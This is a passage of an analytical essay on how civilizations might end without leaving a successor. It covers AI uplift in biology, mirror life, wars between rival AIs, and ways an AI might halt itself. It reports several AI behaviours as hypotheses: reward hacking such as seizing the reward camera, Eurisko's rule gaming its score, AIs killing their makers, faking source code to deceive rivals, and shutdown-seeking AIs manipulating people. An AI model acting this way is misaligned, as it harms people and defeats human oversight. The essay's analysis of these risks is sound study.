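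AI companies try to keep *E* low by restricting access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and these restrictions don't affect comparable models that anyone can download and modify.

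Governments can add barriers outside the model. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times's *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article reports that RAND considers no single safeguard enough and proposes combining limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. If four barriers each independently stopped nine attempts in ten, they would reduce *EP* ten-thousandfold and lengthen the median lifetime in Sotos's model from 700 years to seven million. Real barriers are less independent, because an attacker skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next.

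### Tests of AI assistance in biology

Language models already contain a great deal of biological knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by a co-author of a later laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models answered over 17% of computer-based biology problems correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. "Uplift" is the usual word for this kind of gain.

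Uplift is much harder to show in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best language models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

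Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

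Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have slightly hindered novices or moderately helped them, but a very large benefit from these models looks unlikely.

The trial had too few successes to settle much more. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing several tasks is the product of the chances for each, so it soon becomes small. About 6% of participants succeeded, so one or two lucky ones could change the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

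It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether a novice could complete such a project, though the low success rates in both groups suggest that very few could. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and many used it badly or very little. Joe Torres, a co-author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers "that looked plausible but were wrong".

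Newer models make fewer of those mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They found that wrong advice, as well as inexperience, had caused some of the failures. The 2026 models no longer made several of the most serious errors and coped better with badly written questions. They concluded that a new trial could find more uplift. No randomized laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the best measurement of novice uplift comes from models more than a year old.

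The companies' own assessments are more recent, though outsiders can only partly check them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic divides the danger into two levels, CB-1 for existing chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

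Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not cross the second threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on tests in which teams of experts worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it.

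None of these tests measures *E* directly. A person counts towards *E* only if they can make a weapon and spread it well enough to end civilization, which is much harder than helping to make a known weapon or completing a few laboratory tasks. The evidence suggests that AI is making people more capable in biology, perhaps experts most of all. It gives no reason to think that *E* is anywhere near a million, or the 350 million that a short period of danger would require.

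### Mirror life

Most engineered diseases would threaten one species, but mirror life might damage much of the biosphere. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. No one has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against doing so.

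Living things recognise one another by shape. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Katarzyna Adamala, who compares this to a left glove that won't fit a right hand. Immune systems might not notice mirror bacteria, and the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that the scientists' 300-page technical report claimed such bacteria could spread across the world, fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. McCarty and Moorhouse stress that the risks are uncertain. Mirror bacteria also might not thrive, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them.

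RAND saw the need to hunt down isolated communities as an obstacle to extinction by disease. If the warning about mirror life is right, it would remove that obstacle. Mirror bacteria that lived in soil and water and killed crops could reach those communities, or starve them, without further help. They could also leave a poorer biosphere for any survivors or later species.

Mirror life could come from well-meant research as easily as from malice. A few scientists had hoped to use mirror cells to make medicines, but several of those who warned about mirror life argued in Think Global Health that the benefits do not justify the danger. Mirror-life research is easier to restrict than ordinary biotechnology, because a civilization could give up mirror bacteria and keep nearly all of its medicine. For the same reason, mirror life is a weak candidate for a near-universal filter, unless malicious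 actors could eventually make it themselves.

A 2024 estimate put the ability to make mirror bacteria "at least a decade away", and slides in the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025) gave a range of 10 to 30 years. AI might shorten that time. If Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI is right, AI might still be able to survive without humans before anyone can make a mirror bacterium. Lee's forecast is much slower, and under it mirror bacteria could arrive decades before self-sufficient AI.

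### Machines outlast a pandemic

A disease that killed everyone would not destroy any power stations, chips or robots. It would therefore leave no AI successor only if the machines could not maintain themselves, and they would be able to do so sooner than if a nuclear war had destroyed much of that infrastructure.

A pandemic might even leave machines better prepared to run without people. Unless it killed almost everyone at once, for weeks or months people would be too ill or too frightened to go to work. Governments would want robots to run the grid, deliver food and staff hospitals, and would probably hand over as much control as the technology allowed. Engineers could also shut down data centres and factories properly before they died or fled, leaving the equipment in better condition than a sudden collapse would.

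Cotra thought an AI might need a few thousand human workers. If that many workers survived the pandemic, the AI would have good reason to protect them until it could do without them, and they would have good reason to want its help. The surviving humans and the AI could therefore recover together.

Sotos suggested that his model could apply to a civilization of networked machines if malicious software spread among them. He added that the machines might be easier to destroy than living things because copies of the same software are less diverse. This would be a further danger for a machine population that had outlived its makers. But unlike people, software can remain as inactive copies on disconnected hardware.

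The best reason to take this route seriously is that the most likely attackers are human and could act as soon as they had the means, perhaps decades before AI could survive without people.

However, the means to cause such a pandemic may arrive near the end of the vulnerable period. The 2025 trial suggests that a language model's knowledge is of limited use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. Robotic laboratories that did this work for hundreds of millions of people would make *E* much larger, but they would need reliable robots, automated supplies and AI that could fix faults. Machines with those abilities would already have much of what they need to keep running after the last person died.

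## War between rival AI systems that destroys them all

An AI that destroys its makers after it can operate without them becomes their successor. But if several AIs become self-sufficient at about the same time, they might fight, and a destructive enough war could leave neither people nor machines. Unlike the earlier routes, this one remains possible after AI becomes self-sufficient. The rivals would have to be roughly equal in strength, fail to agree on a better alternative to war, and then fight one that no side won.

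### How several AIs could arise at once

Many writers on superintelligence have expected only one to emerge. They reason that the first AI to improve itself will keep getting better at doing so until nobody can challenge it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* calls this outcome "unipolar", as opposed to a future shaped by several superintelligences. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how far the first AI is ahead of the second.

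In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed in 2018 that the first AI and the second would arrive seven days apart, based on about 100 teams spread over two years. They also considered 1,000 teams spread over one year, which would shorten the gap to about eight hours. They added that most such teams were building narrow AI. As a precedent for a close race, they gave the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers within hours of each other in 1876.

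The result depends heavily on how many teams are in the race. If *n* teams succeed at random times within *T* days, the chance that the first is more than *x* days ahead of the second is (1 − *x*/*T*)^*n*. With 100 teams and two years, the first AI has only a 1.5% chance of a 30-day lead. But Turchin and Denkenberger counted only about ten main players, which would raise the chance to 66%.

A month's lead might not be decisive. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the leader's advantage grows. But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may instead be logarithmic, which would let the followers catch up. A second team could also steal the first team's methods or learn from its mistakes. Turchin and Denkenberger expected many rivals to settle into two camps, because weaker players tend to side with one of the two strongest.

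### Why rivals would arm themselves

A convergent goal is one that almost any agent would adopt as a means to its final goals. The usual examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources, and Turchin and Denkenberger argued that military power is another. They reasoned that goals covering the whole Earth, or without any limit, would conflict with those of states, other laboratories and other AIs, so an AI with such goals would need the means to kill its opponents or override their will.

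Even an AI that wants to protect everyone has to arm itself, so that it can stop other AIs from harming them. An AI with no interest in maximizing anything faces the same pressure, because if it does not arm, it will lose to one that does.

This argument better explains why rivals would prepare for war than why they would fight. Countries keep armies for similar reasons but spend most years at peace. The argument is also weaker for AIs with modest goals, which would need weapons only if an ambitious rival threatened them.

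Turchin and Denkenberger thought a war between AIs could be a cyber war, an economic war of attrition or a "hot" war with physical weapons, and could change from one kind to another whenever this helped one side. Two military AIs might also go from a stable stand-off to open attack within minutes or milliseconds. Something similar happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another.

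### The bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides want, so two intelligent rivals should prefer a deal that reflects their strength and avoids the damage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, expressed this in a simple model of two states, A and B, that dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*, so A expects *p* − *a* from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A peaceful deal that gives A a share *x* is better for both than war if

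*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so as long as war causes some loss, there are deals that both sides should prefer to it. In Fearon's example, two players can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it with equal chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same model covers a war with a chance *d* of destroying everything, including both rivals. A then expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace gives them an extra *d* to share. If two equal rivals face a 30% chance that war destroys everything, each expects 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35 of the prize, from fighting. Both therefore gain from any peaceful split between 35:65 and 65:35.

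The more likely a war is to leave no survivors, the more its participants gain by avoiding it, which is a serious difficulty for the idea that AIs regularly wipe one another out. Suppose two evenly matched rivals value victory at 1 and defeat or mutual destruction at 0. If war has a 90% chance of destroying both, the expected value of fighting is only 0.05 for each, and almost any deal would be better.

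Fearon assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An AI that did might prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. An AI might also value its rival's losses. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extended Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warned that spite could arise in training. If developers keep the AIs that score best relative to their opponents, they may select for AIs that accept a loss to inflict a larger one. He thought it unlikely that any AI would be so spiteful that it would not count war as a loss, but even mild spite makes fewer deals acceptable.

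### What could still cause a war

Rivals may disagree about who would win. Suppose two AIs both believe that war would destroy everyone with probability *d*, and each gives itself a probability *q* of winning otherwise. Each then demands at least *q*(1 − *d*) of the prize, so no split can satisfy both if 2*q*(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. When *d* is 30%, this happens if both are more than about 71% confident of winning. When *d* is above 50%, it cannot happen, because even two AIs certain of victory would together demand less than the whole prize. Overconfidence can therefore cause a war that is likely to destroy everyone only if the rivals also underestimate that danger.

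Sharing information should correct such mistakes, but Fearon pointed out that each side gains by bluffing. A weak side wants to look strong to get a better deal, so its opponent has little reason to believe its claims. Clifton noted that telling the truth can also be dangerous, because an AI might reveal a weakness that puts it at a decisive disadvantage.

Even with perfect information, the rivals may be unable to trust each other's promises. This matters most when power is shifting, as it would be among AIs that are still improving. Suppose A and B are equally matched today, but by next month B will have a 95% chance of winning any war that doesn't destroy them both. If the chance of destroying both is 30%, A can expect a 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, share of the total from attacking now, and 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035, from fighting later. B would promise A a permanent share of 0.4 to prevent an attack.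 But next month B could cut that share to 0.04, and A would still do better to accept it than to fight. A foresees this and attacks today, although both would have preferred the original deal.

B could prevent the attack by giving A something today that B could never take back. The more dangerous war is, the less B has to give up. If fighting had a 95% chance of destroying everything, A would expect only 0.025 from attacking now, so a small concession would be enough.

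Rivals may fight because a prize cannot be divided. Fearon found this explanation less convincing for states, because they can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two AIs with plans for the whole galaxy would have plenty to divide, but an AI whose goal was to be the only AI in existence could not settle for half. A lottery also works only if the loser accepts the result, which again requires a promise that both sides can trust.

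*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a danger of being able to make binding promises. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. An AI that can rewrite its own code could bind itself just as firmly, and it has a reason to do so before its rival does.

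In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs alter themselves so that they will always punish bullying, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Years later they meet, discover that their standards conflict, and are locked into all-out war. Even a small difference can lead to war. If two equal rivals have each committed to accept no less than 0.55, they have to fight, even though either would have preferred 0.45 to the 0.35 it expects from war.

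An obvious objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee this outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the advantage of going first pushes an AI to commit before it has thought enough to see the danger. He said he held his claims weakly and did not think disaster was the default outcome. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that the problem was manageable. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster. Clifton similarly suggested a series of fallback commitments, under which AIs whose first demands clash would bargain again before fighting.

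### Inspecting code and merging

AIs may have ways of building trust that people lack. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, proposed that AIs could show each other their source code to prove that they will cooperate. Clifton suggested that they could protect their secrets by having copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a deal. He also suggested that they could make a treaty binding by jointly building a new AI whose goal is to carry it out, which he called a "value handshake". Turchin and Denkenberger thought that two friendly AIs with compatible goals might merge.

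Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argued in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an AI might change its own goals to become a better bargainer. If a rival could see that an AI no longer responded to blackmail, the rival would have no reason to try it. But an AI could also change its goals to make its own threats more believable. Both uses work only if others can observe at least part of the AI's goals.

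An AI may find it hard to verify what a rival will do. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed out that an AI could fake its source code. It might show its rival a trustworthy program and run a different one elsewhere. Today's neural networks are also hard to check, because an engineer can have every number in a network and still not know what it will do.

Clifton gave further reasons for doubt. An AI that stops to build a more transparent version of itself may fall behind. Early AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. Even very advanced AIs might be too complex to check, if the only way to learn how hard one would fight was to run simulations that need a lot of computing power.

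Greater intelligence does not guarantee better bargaining. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats bargaining as a distinct skill, which an agent can lack even if it is good at everything else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI could mediate disputes, monitor agreements and find compromises that people missed. But people also adopt AI to gain an advantage over competitors, which could make conflicts faster and larger.

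Payne's crisis games recently tested how AIs handle such conflicts. His language models never made a concession. They had a reason to bluff and no way to make a binding promise, two conditions that can lead to war in Fearon's model. The games provide little evidence about AIs that can inspect each other's code.

Bargaining is therefore most likely to fail among early AIs, which are powerful enough to fight but not yet able to build trust. If these AIs still depend on people for power and chips, their war would leave no successor, because any AI that survived the fighting would stop running without those people. The same is true of any other catastrophe that happens before AI is self-sufficient.

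### A victor or one surviving copy

A war between AIs could kill everyone without destroying the AIs. People might die because the rivals' computers were in their cities or because weapons spread beyond their targets. An AI might also attack people to pressure a rival that cared about them. Turchin and Denkenberger described two military AIs that each try to kill everyone on the other side, so that together they target the whole population. They also expected the rivals to be hidden and widely distributed, which would make precise attacks impossible and increase human deaths. But this dispersal would also help the AIs survive.

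A war between AI systems leaves a successor if one side wins. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers such a war nearly certain and expects a sudden, silent strike that leaves one victor. The essayist also acknowledges that the attacker would have to find every backup, and that dormant or hidden copies might escape.

A losing AI system can also become a successor if one of its sites survives with a working copy of the system, power, chips and enough robots to rebuild. The number of such sites matters a great deal. If each of 50 sites independently has a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that the war destroys them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With 200 sites, that chance falls to about 0.004%.

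War would destroy all 50 sites 99.9% of the time only if each site's chance of survival were about one in 50,000 or less. Rivals that expected to be attacked would also prepare more sites, hide some, and leave a few idle so that they gave off little heat or radio noise. However, a backup on a disk in a vault would not be enough, because restarting the AI and rebuilding would require working machinery.

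The real weakness of this calculation is its assumption that the sites survive or fail independently. Suppose there is a probability *c* that a single cause destroys all *n* sites, and that otherwise each survives independently with probability *s*. The chance of total loss is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*n*

If a shared cause destroys every site in 50% of wars, and each site otherwise has an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance of losing them all is 54% with 50 sites and still 50% with 200. Extra sites give no protection against the shared cause. With 200 sites, total loss would reach 99.9% only if the shared cause struck in about 99.9% of wars.

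### What could make the losses total

The most direct possibility is a doomsday device, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described as a weapon that would destroy the world, including its owner, if an enemy crossed some line. The device makes the threat of retaliation credible by taking the decision out of its owner's hands. Turchin and Denkenberger warned that if several AIs build such devices with mutually exclusive conditions, catastrophe is inevitable. For example, one device might go off unless a particular AI controls the world's chip factories by a certain date, and another might go off if that AI does.

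A device can deter only rivals that know about it, so an AI would want to announce its device as early as possible. A rival that learned of it in time could avoid setting a conflicting condition. The disaster therefore requires both AIs to commit to their conditions before either learns of the other's.

The owner also has a good reason to keep a copy of itself out of the device's reach. This can make its threat more believable, because it would expect to survive using the device, but the surviving copy would be a successor.

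It is also unclear what such a device would be. A disease would kill people but leave the machines running, and a computer deep underground might still work on a planet too hot for humans. Machines that reproduced themselves and took apart every other machine would be closer to such a device. But if they could keep doing so indefinitely, they would themselves be a successor, even without much intelligence. To leave no successor, they would have to take apart all the other machines and then fail for lack of some essential part or material.

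Dependence on the same industries could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Two AIs may own separate data centres but buy chips from the same factories, so an attack on one rival's suppliers would also cut off the attacker's supply. If both knew this, they would have another reason to avoid war, but they might not have time to work it out if the war began within minutes.

Destroying the factories that rival AI systems share would eliminate them all only while their robots are not good enough to rebuild from scrap before the survivors' chips wear out. Once there are several complete industrial bases, or even one away from Earth, a war could eliminate every AI only if the combatants found and destroyed each base.

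Sites on different continents can also fail together if they have the same flaw. Copies of one AI share its software, and different AIs may use the same chips. Both sides could have the flaw if the rival is a copy that the first AI's owners sent after it. Malicious software that erased memories or damaged the chips' built-in programs could then spread from the target back to the attacker.

An attacker that knew about the flaw would normally fix its own copies first. A total loss is more likely if the attacker is too rushed to do so, or if each side attacks through a flaw that the other has missed. Even then, the attack would have to reach copies that were offline or ran on unusual hardware. A software attack might also leave most factories and robots intact, so one isolated machine with an uninfected copy could take over almost everything it needed.

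Turchin and Denkenberger noted that if an AI halts, its autonomous weapons could continue the war. The weapons might destroy sites that had survived the main exchange, then stop working when they ran out of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. This would leave no successor even though neither side had aimed for total destruction. But the weapons would have to find every hidden site before they wore out, and a site that could repair itself would only have to outlast them.

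## An AI that wins and then destroys itself

An AI that outlives its makers could still be consistent with our seeing no sign of alien civilizations if it destroyed itself before it spread to another star. That might have to happen quickly, because an AI with a whole planet's factories could probably build industry in space sooner than Ivliev expected humanity to.

Turchin and Denkenberger were mainly concerned with how AI halting would affect people still living under the AI's control. If one AI ran everything and then stopped, people could lose their infrastructure, brain implants and protection against other AIs all at once, so a halt might kill the AI's makers as well as end the AI. They considered late halting unlikely, though they gave no figure, and hoped that a superhuman AI would find a way to recover from most faults, such as a "safe mode". A halt is final only if it stops every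 working copy of the AI and leaves nothing that can restart one.

### What Turing's proof rules out

Turchin and Denkenberger support the possibility of a halt by citing Alan Turing's proof, from the 1930s, that the halting problem has no general solution. They take this to mean that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when an AI will halt, but the proof does not establish this.

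Turing showed that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

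People and AIs can still prove how particular programs will behave. A program that counts down from ten and then ends obviously halts. Programmers prove that less obvious programs halt by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall below zero. A self-improving AI could limit itself to designs whose behaviour it could prove, though it would lose some flexibility. Turing's result also doesn't show how likely a program is to halt, since a program may run for a billion years even if nobody can prove whether it halts.

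Löb's theorem, which Turchin and Denkenberger also mention, may be a more serious obstacle. It implies that a consistent system of mathematical reasoning cannot prove its own reliability. An AI that accepted only proofs might therefore be unable to show that a new version of itself, reasoning the same way, was trustworthy. Human engineers have the same limitation and rely on testing, and an AI could too.

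### Faults during self-improvement

When an AI makes a large change to itself, it has to write new code, test it, stop the running version and start the new one. It may lose control of its surroundings during the restart. The new code may contain faults, and a complex AI has so many possible internal states that it could never test them all. A decaying atom could flip one bit in the description of the AI's goals. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that an AI with rivals would accept more of these risks to stay ahead.

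Some faults could stop every copy of an AI on the same day. Many older computers store the date as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1970, which will overflow in January 2038. Ordinary tests can miss such a fault for decades.

A cautious AI could keep its previous version, update one site at a time and wait between updates. Many machines already have a watchdog timer, a small separate circuit that restarts a computer when it stops responding. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of permanently destroying the AI, it would take nearly 700 rewrites to eliminate 99.9% of such AIs. An AI that noticed the danger could stop rewriting itself long before that.

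The robots might also keep operating without the AI that directed them. Turchin and Denkenberger feared that such robots could evolve into a swarm or a self-replicating "grey goo", which would itself be a successor.

### Revolt by subsystems or copies

A large AI could also come into conflict with parts of itself. Turchin and Denkenberger describe self-copying code that spreads inside the AI like a virus, and subsystems that compete for resources. Robots on a distant expedition might stop obeying because signals take too long to reach them. A new version that the AI built as a test might resist deletion.

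If some AIs rebel against the rest and win, the rebels are the surviving successor. Robots on a distant expedition have already left the planet, and a new version that defeats the old one takes over the same factories. A revolt leaves no successor only if the two sides destroy each other or if a parasite ruins the system it depends on.

Turchin and Denkenberger's example of a parasite comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to discover rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. They write that a self-replicating rule killed it. Lenat himself describes two less dramatic problems. One rule got almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko found something valuable. Another rule was to delete every rule Eurisko had invented, on the grounds that they were all bad. Eurisko had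 invented that rule too, and happened to delete it early, which ended the purge. Lenat dealt with the scoring trick by preventing the rules from changing a small part of the program.

Eurisko won a national war-game tournament with a fleet it had developed over some 10,000 simulated battles. Lenat, quoted by the journalist George Johnson, estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He had occasionally noticed flawed design rules that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct on its own. An AI that had killed its makers would have nobody to catch such flaws. But Eurisko's flaws mostly wasted its time, and anyone with a copy and a computer can restart halted software. Eurisko's code was running again in 2024, about four decades later.

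### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving it a numerical reward and letting it learn which actions increase the total. An AI that could change its own reward might lose interest in everything else, like a drug addict. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that it might then stop all outside activity and that the risk would add up with each round of self-improvement. They also described a less peaceful version, in which the AI keeps building larger blocks of memory to hold a larger reward.

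In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would secure its reward by taking control of its surroundings. Cohen and Hutter summarised the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An AI sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. From its experience so far, the AI can't tell whether the reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the AI tries to control what the camera sees.

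The AI would always have a reason to protect the camera further, because a person, an asteroid or a cosmic ray might damage it, and using more energy could always make this slightly less likely. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* points out that, unlike a heroin addict, such an AI could still plan effectively.

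If this argument is right, reward hacking could kill an AI's makers but would leave a successor with a strong reason to survive. An AI that tried to protect itself from asteroids would probably also try to build spacecraft.

An AI might go idle if it cared very little about the future. Suppose it values each day's reward half as much as the previous day's. A reward 30 days away is then worth less than a billionth of today's, so the AI has no reason to protect its camera from an asteroid due next year. But it also has no reason to spend months planning to overthrow its makers. An AI that cared enough about the future to win would normally also care enough to defend its reward afterwards.

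The AI might still go idle if it tampered with its beliefs as well as its reward, and became certain that the maximum reward would last forever. No action would then seem better than any other, so it might let its power stations fail. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason not to make the change, so the change would probably have to happen by mistake. The argument from Cohen and his colleagues also depends on assumptions, including that the AI tests rival explanations and plans far ahead. Training with rewards can also produce an AI that pursues something other than reward, and such an AI might neither go idle nor build a fortress.

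### A completed task

An AI might halt because it had finished its job. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) explains why it may be hard for an AI to treat a job as finished. In its example, an AI's goal is to have at least a thousand paperclips, and it gains nothing from having more. After making a thousand, it still sees some chance that it has failed, perhaps because it miscounted. It makes a million to be safe and becomes 99.999% confident, but no amount of checking gets it to 100%. It therefore keeps acquiring resources until it is competing with people.

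They call this behaviour "entrenchment". An AI will behave this way if it maximizes expected value, never completely rules out an error and cares only about reaching its goal. Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make more, but the AI might keep recounting them. A deadline works better because nothing the AI does afterwards can change whether it met the deadline. However, an AI that is unsure of the date might still carry on.

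An AI that stopped once it was confident enough that it had met its goal would avoid entrenchment, but it would also have less reason to kill its makers, since an easier plan would usually be enough. The main exception is an AI that somebody has ordered to kill everyone. It might obey, become confident that nobody was left, and switch itself off. But it would need robots and working power stations to find the last survivors. If these had standing instructions to maintain themselves, they could keep running after the AI had stopped.

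### Loss of goals on reflection

A long-lived AI might start to doubt its goals. The philosopher David Hume argued that facts about how the world is cannot establish how it ought to be. An AI that accepted this might decide that its goals were arbitrary and halt. Turchin and Denkenberger consider this especially likely for an AI that can modify its goals. They list other "philosophical landmines": the AI might find a contradiction in its goals, conclude that it lives in a simulation, or doubt that it exists.

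If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite value, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged. An AI that judged its actions by total value would then rate them all as equally good, including doing nothing.

None of these ideas would necessarily stop an AI from acting. Stopping is also a choice, and an AI with no justification for any goal has no justification for stopping either. People who accept Hume's argument still live ordinary lives. An AI that chooses whichever action its program scores highest can keep acting without knowing why the score matters. It could also avoid the problem of infinite value by counting only the difference its actions make.

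The AI would also have to lose its goals after taking over, or its makers would survive, but before launching self-reproducing probes, which would be its successors. An AI that thinks much faster than people might encounter most of these arguments in its first week, long before it took over.

### AI that prefers to die

An ideally rational AI would choose death in some circumstances. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

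In AIXI's model, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing, so a total of 0.97 means a 3% chance of death at that step. They proved that such an agent treats death exactly like an endless state with a reward of zero.

The range of the rewards therefore matters. Suppose an agent can either live for ten more days at a reward of 0.6 a day or die at once. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If every reward were 1 lower, living would be worth −4 and dying would still be worth 0, so the agent would choose to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choice, but here it does because the value of death stays at 0. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and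 the best when they range from −1 to 0.

This result applies to an agent that knows how its environment works and can take an action that leads to certain death. Its designers could prevent the reversal by giving death an explicit reward that shifted along with the other rewards. Martin and colleagues suggested using the effect as a safety device, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became dangerously capable, but they warned that a suicidal AI would itself be a safety risk.

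An AI with negative rewards would shut itself down at the first opportunity, which would usually come before it could destroy civilization, because switching off a computer is easier. An AI would win first only if its prospects turned from good to bad after the victory. This could happen if its makers rewarded it for completing tasks and penalized it slightly for every idle hour. Once they were dead, it would receive only the penalties, though an AI that foresaw this would keep them alive.

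Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. The makers put obstacles in the way, such as locking the off button in a safe that the AI can open only by hacking. The AI does useful work in exchange for access to the button. If it learns to hack, it should open the safe and shut itself down, so it would not need to use its new skill against people. Such an AI also avoids most entrenchment, because once shut down it cannot keep checking whether it succeeded.

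An AI whose goal is to be shut down might still harm people to achieve it. It could manipulate or frighten them into switching it off, or destroy itself with a bomb that also killed many people. If it expected people to stop it from trying again after a failed attempt, it might take away their power first. Goldstein and Robinson thought a direct attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, because people who discovered a plot to take their power could interfere. They also pointed out that people could simply let the AI shut down.

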